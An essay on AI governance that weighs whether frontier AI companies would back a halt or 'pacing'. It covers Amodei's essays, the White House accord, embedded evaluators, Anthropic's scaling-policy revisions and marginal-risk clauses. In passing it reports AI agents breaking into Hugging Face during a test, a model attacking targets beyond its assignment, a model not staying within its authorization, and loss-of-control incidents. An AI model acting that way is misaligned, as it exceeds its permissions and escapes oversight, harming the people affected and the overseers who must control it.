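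Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. The act applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. He said that courts usually reserve the highest fines for severe violations, and that financial firms already have 72 hours to report a cyberattack. He added that the act would have almost no force if companies could always fix a violation before facing a penalty.

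Bores was right about small companies, since a company that spends $100 million on one training run isn't small. Clark had a better point about definitions, because officials may overlook serious faults if companies must report every trivial one. But the act would not have stopped anyone from training a model. If Anthropic found a reporting deadline hard to accept, lawmakers had little reason to think it would welcome a halt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the act in December 2025.

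Anthropic did better on SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. The law is mild. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), companies only have to report incidents that pass a high threshold.

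The companies' money followed a similar pattern. When Bores and Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, ran for Congress, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that the industry's new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, would try to make an example of them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund one of these super PACs. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Wiener and Bores also had supporters who wanted stricter rules, and Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day.

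The two companies differed, and Anthropic could fairly say that it had spent money and sacrificed goodwill to promote regulation, but the regulation it promoted concerned transparency and safeguards. Neither company asked during these years for a law that would stop it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. When the head of a leading AI company says this, he makes it more likely to be true, because officials who might have considered a halt learn that even the worried developers think it hopeless.

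### Amodei's call to slow down

Eight months later Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. The essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies. It proposes three steps:

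- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law requires it.
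- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Musk's version would leave the most dangerous systems running inside the companies, which is where the OpenAI agents had escaped from.

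Amodei also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. He wrote that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

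This is a good argument about research, since researchers probably learn more from a month with a dangerous system than with a harmless one. But it leaves out what diplomats and lawmakers could have done. Governments may need years to negotiate an agreement, train inspectors and learn to trace computer chips, and none of that work requires a dangerous model. With a serious effort in 2023, some of that work might have been done in time for the companies that wanted to slow down three years later.

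### Pacing and halting

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Under a pacing agreement, companies would take longer over each system but keep building more capable ones, which they would stop doing under a joint halt.

Barnett and Scher (2025), like Rob Bensinger, work at MIRI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they define a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers are justifiably confident that they can continue without risking catastrophe. They think this could take decades. Before a halt, they want governments to build an "off switch," the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand.

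Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three alternatives: a race led by the American government, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They judge that the risk of losing control of AI would be low with a halt, medium in the standoff, and high in the other two cases. These ratings are opinions that people who share MIRI's outlook would be likely to reach. But Barnett and Scher also say that a halt would be difficult to bring about and would delay the benefits of AI, and they don't consider it a complete strategy.

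Someone who doubts that a halt is wise now can still support the off switch. A company that calls a halt infeasible has a particular reason to support it, because a halt is infeasible in large part for lack of inspectors and legal powers. Amodei supports some measures of this kind, though for a different purpose. He backs three bills to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, which governments would also need to know to enforce a halt.

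In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) set out principles for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei wanted states to be able to pass stricter laws, a clear change from Clark's preference for a single national rule. The plan goes well beyond anything Anthropic had supported before, because parts of it would restrain the company's own research.

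### Whether Amodei would want everyone to stop

In the same essay, Amodei states the net-effect justification plainly. He writes that Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. They would do this through a "race to the top," in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

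He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the point about authoritarian states is part of the net-effect justification, and it is an objection only to a pause that excludes them. The other points would apply even if China stopped too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. If Amodei would oppose even that, Mowshowitz wants him to say that the benefits and his confidence in safety are enough to decide the matter. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose it, and says Amodei's essay doesn't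 explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice in time if it couldn't.

There is a serious case against even a universal pause. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. By a simple count of expected deaths, however, cutting extinction risk by 0.4 percentage points would more than offset a year of delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he once put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. By his own figures, a pause of that length would be worthwhile if everyone joined. He would answer that pacing can provide the same extra time without a stop, but that depends on whether anyone actually slows down.

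### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

The companies couldn't arrange a halt alone. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins." China's reaction to Amodei's essay was also hostile. In late September, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. This is far from a halt, but it weakens the claim that China will not discuss the subject.

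On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance. On December 3 officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date too.

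The accord covers how carefully each company monitors its models. It does not limit how fast anyone may make those models more capable, so the signatories could keep all their promises and still race harder than before.

There was also little sign of a slower pace by early December. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that it had also published figures on how its base models' perplexity had changed over the years. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve, and OpenAI suggested that the industry could use it to track and pace progress. A shared measure would be useful because companies need one before they can agree on a limit to the pace of progress. But nobody had yet proposed a limit that would bind OpenAI.

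### Whether the evaluators are in place

The promise to embed evaluators was the easiest to keep, because each company could do it alone. By December both had let evaluators in, though neither had given them the same full access as an employee.

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed hard bargaining, as both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over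 what evaluators could publish. A second evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has much less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, soon after California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. It signed agreements with four organizations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is looking for models that secretly work against their developers. METR is assessing OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce is checking OpenAI's own tests of alignment, and Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

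Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

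Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet the pledge Altman made in September. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, proposes an independent standard. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports published by evaluators at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising alarms. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, so its assessment will not be continuous. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, outsiders might have overestimated the program.

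Outside evaluators have already told the public something it needed to know. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models, and the report prompted calls for a law against recursive self-improvement. Evaluators could also give each side in a halt confidence that the others are keeping their word, as Franck's committee wanted uranium inspectors to do for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. So far, though, the companies have not agreed to slow down.

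### Cheap talk

Critics can say that a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown that the president has already refused. A company that offers to stop if everyone else does will not have to stop as long as somebody refuses, but it still gains a reputation for responsibility.

The value of such an offer depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer to race while the others stood still, their promises are worthless without enforcement. But if each would prefer to stop provided that the others did, mainly doubt about one another holds them back, and a public offer can help a good deal by removing some of that doubt. OpenAI representatives have told reporters that they discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). This suggests that at least one company thought the others might be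 willing.

A company can make its offer to stop more convincing by publishing its terms, naming the rivals that would have to join, and supporting a bill that would impose those terms on all of them. Amodei's principles for legislation are a step in this direction, but they describe terms for slowing down rather than stopping.

### Rules that favor the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him write the rules. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and a rule that slows every company may preserve the leader's advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares while describing a possible market worth $30 trillion.

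This objection applies more strongly to pacing than to a halt. Large companies can afford audits, evaluators and long safety reviews, and requiring them may keep out challengers who can't. A halt would also protect the leaders from being overtaken, but it would wipe out most of the growth their investors are paying for, so lobbying for one would be an odd way to pursue profit.

Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small firms, as Bores did with his threshold of $100 million. Karpf's objection is a good reason for lawmakers to take the companies' evidence about the danger but leave the drafting to people with no financial stake in the rules.

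### Competition law

Competing companies are not normally allowed to agree to produce less, and agreeing to delay better AI models looks much the same. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings and bridges, but the court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. Courts could also reject a safety argument from AI companies that agreed privately to pause. Congress could solve the problem by exempting such agreements.

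Competition law is a real obstacle to AI companies agreeing among themselves to pause, but it does not excuse them from lobbying for a halt required by law. American courts have long held that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would restrict competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore publish a joint appeal for a law that halts all three.

### Overruling the companies

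Some advocates of a halt don't want the companies' help. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments not to negotiate with the companies. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, co-wrote the book. The page argues that a plan that depends on Altman's agreement is unworkable, and that the right plan would probably draw loud opposition from him and the other chief executives. It says governments need advice from people who understand chips, data centers and foreign compliance, and that people who are good at making AI more capable should have no veto over efforts to stop them.

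The virologists who paused their own research also decided when to resume it, and a halt that AI companies could end when they liked would have the same defect. So to meet the condition, a company has to support a law under which others would decide when it may start again. Offering to help design a halt that suits the company isn't enough.

But governments can benefit from the companies' support without giving them a veto. In the fall of 2026, the president was calling the danger a hoax, and officials who wanted to act had to explain why they knew better than the firms whose products they would be banning. A company that publicly asked for its own work to stop would spare them that explanation. It could also no longer defend itself by saying that society had never offered it a way out of the race.

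## Promising not to push or release frontier capabilities

The third condition restricts the company's own work, because a company can warn the public and lobby for a halt while building as fast as ever. The company could promise not to train models more capable than any rival's, which would slow its research, or promise only not to release them, which would let it keep building in private. Ben Pace's second morally murky company would stay behind the frontier and bind its employees as well.

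Such a promise limits the harm a company does by taking part. In the earlier example, the total risk was 27.75 percent if the company competed and made its rivals 2 points safer, and 30 percent if it abstained. If it promised instead to stay behind the frontier, it would give up its chance of being first, but it would also stop speeding up the race. If its rivals still learned enough from it to become 2 points safer, the total risk would be 28 percent.

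| The company's choice | Total risk if it is as safe as it believes | Total risk if it is no safer than its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Competes to be first | 27.75% | 31% |
| Promises to stay behind, and does | 28% | 28% |
| Abstains | 30% | 30% |

The promise raises the risk of catastrophe by a quarter of a point if the company is right about its own safety and lowers it by 3 points if the company is wrong. The result no longer depends on the company's opinion of itself, which outsiders have the least reason to trust.

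Anthropic's defenders would say that rivals learn less from a company that stays behind. If staying behind halved the company's influence, the total risk would be 29 percent. That is higher than the risk from competing, if the company is right about itself, but lower than the risk from abstaining.

### Four tests of a promise

A promise also lets a company decide before it is tempted. Anthropic employees have compared this to tying oneself to the mast, as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. His plan worked because his crew, whose ears he had plugged with wax, controlled the ropes and had orders to tighten them if he begged to be let go.

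An AI company usually controls its own. It makes the promise when keeping it is cheap, perhaps years before it has a model that the promise would affect. The promise matters only once keeping it is expensive, for example when the company has a model worth billions of dollars that it can't make safe. By then it has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise, and nobody can stop it. The virologists' pause and the Catholic bishops' conditions had similar weaknesses. Together, these cases suggest four tests:

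- Observable trigger: people outside the company can tell when the promise applies.
- Outside judge: someone with no stake in the answer decides whether it applies.
- Penalty: breaking the promise costs the company more than keeping it.
- No amendment by the promiser alone: the company needs someone else's consent to change the terms.

### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it said the promise might apply, for example, when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

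This promise is more ambitious than staying behind the frontier, because it would remove a competitor from the race and move its staff to the safer project. But OpenAI would estimate the odds itself, and it would also have to decide that a rival shares its values. That would be difficult in an industry whose founders started companies because they didn't trust one another with AGI. The charter doesn't name a judge or a penalty, and OpenAI can amend it.

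The clause also applies only to a rival that is ahead. When OpenAI announced the "AGI era" in September 2026, it was in effect claiming to have reached AGI first, and a company that believes this will not think there is a rival it must assist. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation has no equivalent clause.

### What Anthropic published and what people say it told them

Several people say Anthropic promised them it would not advance the frontier. The best-known is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, who believed the company had an explicit policy against it. A critic of Anthropic reports that another early investor, the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, came away with the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, from which he gathered that Anthropic would build models at or beyond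 the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard.

Anthropic's published statements were weaker. "Core Views", its 2023 account of its strategy, says the company must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also says excessive caution must not leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for research, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. This fits what Gwern says he heard, but it describes Anthropic's past actions and its aims, and contains no pledge about later models.

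In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Some employees later told a critic that holding back had been the company's strategy for a time, but that the company had never explicitly committed to it.

When several people independently remember a similar assurance, they were probably told something like it. But their memories can't establish the exact words, or whether Amodei was describing a plan or making a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should at least have known what people believed, because some of them were making major decisions based on it. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees cited the supposed commitment to him in 2022 as a reason to worry less.

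If the reports are accurate, this promise had a better trigger than any other an AI company has made, because anyone can check whether a new model outperforms everything else on the market. But nobody wrote the promise down, so Anthropic couldn't be held to it.

"Core Views" also commits Anthropic to sounding the alarm if the evidence showed that nobody could make advanced AI safe, so that the world could prevent its development. Until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, Anthropic would act as though this might be true. But it did not say what evidence would count. In July 2025 Ben Mann, one of its co-founders, said the most likely case was an intermediate one, in which the outcome depends on safety research, and he put the chance of an extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10 percent. Anthropic had not said how high that chance would have to be for the company to stop.

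### The scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more specific. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, the policy was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. It set out a scale of "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough, for instance, to help someone make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

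Later versions loosened these terms:

- The first version committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Critics noticed that later versions left this out and that Anthropic had not announced the change.
- In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped a commitment to define each level's tests before training models at the level below. Anthropic acknowledged this only in the change log of the next version.
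- In May 2025, a week before it released the first model under its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard. It no longer had to protect a model against theft by employees with access to the systems that process it.
- On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to a few things whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It moved the more demanding measures, including protection against theft by foreign governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a new Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why Anthropic is going ahead, and a new Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, non-binding goals.

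| Promise | Observable trigger | Outside judge | Penalty | Others must consent to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause, 2018 | Partly: OpenAI estimates the odds | No | None stated | No |
| Reported assurances about the frontier, around 2022 | Yes, if the reports are right | No | Loss of trust | No, and nothing in writing |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Partly: results of capability tests | No | Loss of trust | No |
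| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0, 2026 | Yes for publishing reports, no for stopping | Only in narrow cases | Loss of trust | No |

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had partly worked. It had led the company to build filters that block dangerous requests about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that governments and other companies would act in response to a model crossing a threshold, and they had not.

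One reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company also faced a government more interested in competition than in safety. And no single company could implement some of the safeguards required at the higher levels. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

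Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and had pushed for it for about a year. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he never meant such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, aiming to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to test rules that governments could later adopt. He still thinks it would usually be a mistake for a careful company to stop alone, and would look deluded in the current climate. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding commitment.

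He also says that the pledge put him under enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expects achievable goals to work better, just as he runs a faster five kilometers when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record.

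The comparison works for motivating engineers, but less well for safety. If containing a model requires better safety work than anyone has done before, a developer that only improves on its own past work will not be doing enough.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is valuable because he saw it himself, but it supports a different remedy from the one he chose. The old policy placed heavy burdens on the company if it crossed a threshold, and let the company decide whether it had. One can fix this by removing the burdens, as version 3.0 does, or by having someone else decide. Karnofsky wants outside reviews, and Anthropic had begun trial runs, but the company requires them only when a model is extremely capable and the report is heavily redacted. He explains that a reviewer could publicly criticize the company using secrets that it could not discuss in reply. He adds that impartial reviewers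 are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees know people in AI safety organizations and may donate to them.

These were difficulties in February, but by October METR's staff were working inside Anthropic under terms that gave the company no veto over their findings. They could also judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and then used an exception to escape it, or dropped the pledge openly, and they prefer that it dropped the pledge openly. They value the Risk Reports because these also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and no other frontier company assesses its own internal models in a structured way. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what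 to redact. They also argue that if the problem is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

Anthropic could also have promised to pause if certain named rivals did the same, with an outsider checking on all of them. Karnofsky objects to such terms because Anthropic can't know how capable its rivals' unreleased models are or how well protected they are. METR could help with this too, since it also has staff at OpenAI.

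### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky calls the original policy a first version that he always expected to change. Aysja Johnson replies in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this is misleading. People expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, she writes, but not to remove the if-then commitments. She considers the removal "the breaking of a meaningful promise" because many people relied on the commitments, some in choosing their careers.

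Karnofsky replied that his other big projects had changed almost beyond recognition and that he would never have agreed to limit changes in this one to the details. He suspected there was some truth in the complaints but was surprised at how rarely people said who had promised them what.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. He also quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger now says that he was describing what the policy stated, not promising that it would never change. His words can be read that way, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and a policy that Anthropic could rewrite at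 any time did not settle that.

The text partly supports Karnofsky, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But he concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas admits that he contributed to that impression. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, he writes that the first version and many employees presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He approves of version 3.0 but felt something like grief for the spirit of the first.

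Johnson is right on the most important point, that a company that invites people to rely on its word and benefits when they do owes them more than a clause that lets it change its mind. It also owes them notice. Thomas says that in January 2025 staff had wide access to early discussions of something like version 3.0, so for about a year outsiders were relying on a pledge that people inside the company were planning to replace.

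### Marginal-risk clauses

From the start, the scaling policy had contained an exception called a marginal-risk clause. Such a clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when rivals already pose a similar risk, on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause expanded. In 2023 it was a footnote about an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. In the second version, the clause applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker safeguards and adopts the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

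OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, as long as it publicly announces the change and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

These clauses write the net-effect justification into the promise. The promise was meant to limit what a company could do based on its own estimate that *A* is below *B*, but the clauses excuse the company whenever it estimates that its conduct makes little difference to the total.

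That estimate can be right, because a terrorist who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But the reasoning fails for systems that might escape control, because each system is a separate danger. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance that a company's own model kills everyone from 5 percent to 1 percent, and rivals create an independent risk of 30 percent.

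- Total risk with the safeguard: 1 − (0.70 × 0.99) = 30.7%
- Total risk without it: 1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

Dropping the safeguard still adds 2.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or about 224 million expected deaths, compared with 4 points if there were no rivals. The rivals' recklessness makes the safeguard less valuable but still worth having.

The clauses also let companies excuse one another. If Anthropic and OpenAI each expect the other to pass a threshold without proper safeguards, both may lower their standards without breaking a promise. Each can truthfully say that it added only a little risk, like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every plate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual practice in other industries, where an organization decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable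 and later compares its findings with that standard. Under a marginal-risk clause, the standard instead falls as the industry becomes more dangerous.

METR proposed a stricter exception in 2023. A company could continue only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and keep working with governments toward limits on all developers, including itself.

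Version 3.0 keeps some of this. If Anthropic goes ahead with high-risk systems, it must compare itself with its competitors in a Risk Report and describe what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If it relies partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Karnofsky thinks that METR's version expected too much of a public alarm, because there will often be a long period when a company can't show that its models are safe but also can't convince anyone that they are dangerous. He may be right, but this was easier to argue in February 2026 than after Jacob Coxon resigned that September.

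### Models that OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes hold back a model without having made a lasting promise. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. According to Axios, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. There was good reason for caution. The Next Web reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. It attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

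Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

Both decisions probably cost OpenAI money, and they are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes hold something back. In Astra's case, OpenAI defined the danger level in advance and then applied it to its flagship. But OpenAI also judged the results itself, and it plans to give more people access to the restricted features. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers who expected a new model in October waited only about a month. Rivals and the public can infer little from a decision about one model about what the company will do with the next.

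### What withholding a release does not prevent

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, about 700 of them according to METR, broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests. A promise that covers only releases would not have prevented this. It also would not address the danger Coxon feared most, AI systems that build their successors, because a company can use such systems without selling them. OpenAI's pauses in training that year addressed the danger inside the company more directly.

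Withholding a release may not slow the race. The journalist Karen Hao reports that in 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should make its language model larger as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He hoped to use the lead to make the model safe. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published a paper on how such models improve with size. After OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 that June, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta pressed their own companies to build bigger models. A company that wants to avoid speeding up its rivals has to keep its methods private as well as its products.

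Rivals may also release what the company withholds. If the nearest rival is four months behind, holding back a model keeps its abilities from the public for four months at most. That delay can still be very valuable, for example if software makers use it to fix weaknesses the model has found. A company in fourth place can promise never to release a frontier model without giving anything up, but only the leader can delay a new ability by withholding it, and the leader has the most sales to lose.

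The second-best rule that Gwern described would work well if every company followed it. Nobody would release a better model until somebody else had, so nobody would release one. But if a single rival refuses, the rule only delays the other companies' releases until after that rival's.

The objection about power is more serious. If a company keeps its best systems to itself, it alone can use them to do research, find weaknesses in software or plan its dealings with governments. Anthropic built this possibility into version 3.0, under which it may need an outside reviewer for models that could do the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. Secrecy also conflicts with the duty to warn, because the public judges the danger by the models it can see. A promise to withhold releases should therefore come with a duty to tell outsiders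 what the company has withheld. Anthropic's Risk Reports disclose some of this information, but Anthropic decides which internal models are dangerous enough to include.

### Whether a broken promise is worse than none

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic's apparent commitments did harm before the company dropped them. He says that Anthropic and its staff used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He disputes the last charge. He thinks the point of a voluntary policy was to show lawmakers what worked, and that it showed them that precise thresholds set years in advance did not work well.

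The policy also achieved things that an honest refusal to promise anything would not have. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic's filters against weapons requests would have been much weaker. One group of outside researchers took roughly 40 hours to find a way past the biological filters, and Anthropic then fixed the flaw. But filters that take that long to get past are a real obstacle for an amateur. Other companies have built similar filters.

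A promise that a company later breaks can leave the world safer than if the company had promised nothing, and still wrong the people who relied on it. Breaking it also makes the next promise less useful. The only AI executive Eliezer Yudkowsky could recall keeping an expensive promise about safety was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google agreed to an ethics board. Yudkowsky says that Google then broke the agreement. If governments and rival companies come to expect broken promises, they will not slow down in exchange for one, and a joint halt will be harder to negotiate.

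Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having adopted it. This is sensible because if critics punished companies only for breaking promises, companies would learn to promise nothing, and OpenAI would look better than Anthropic just because it had raised fewer expectations.

### Whether the law can hold a company to its promise

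California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

But the company can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not prevent this. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. A company can make only modest promises in the document the state enforces and put its ambitious ones elsewhere.

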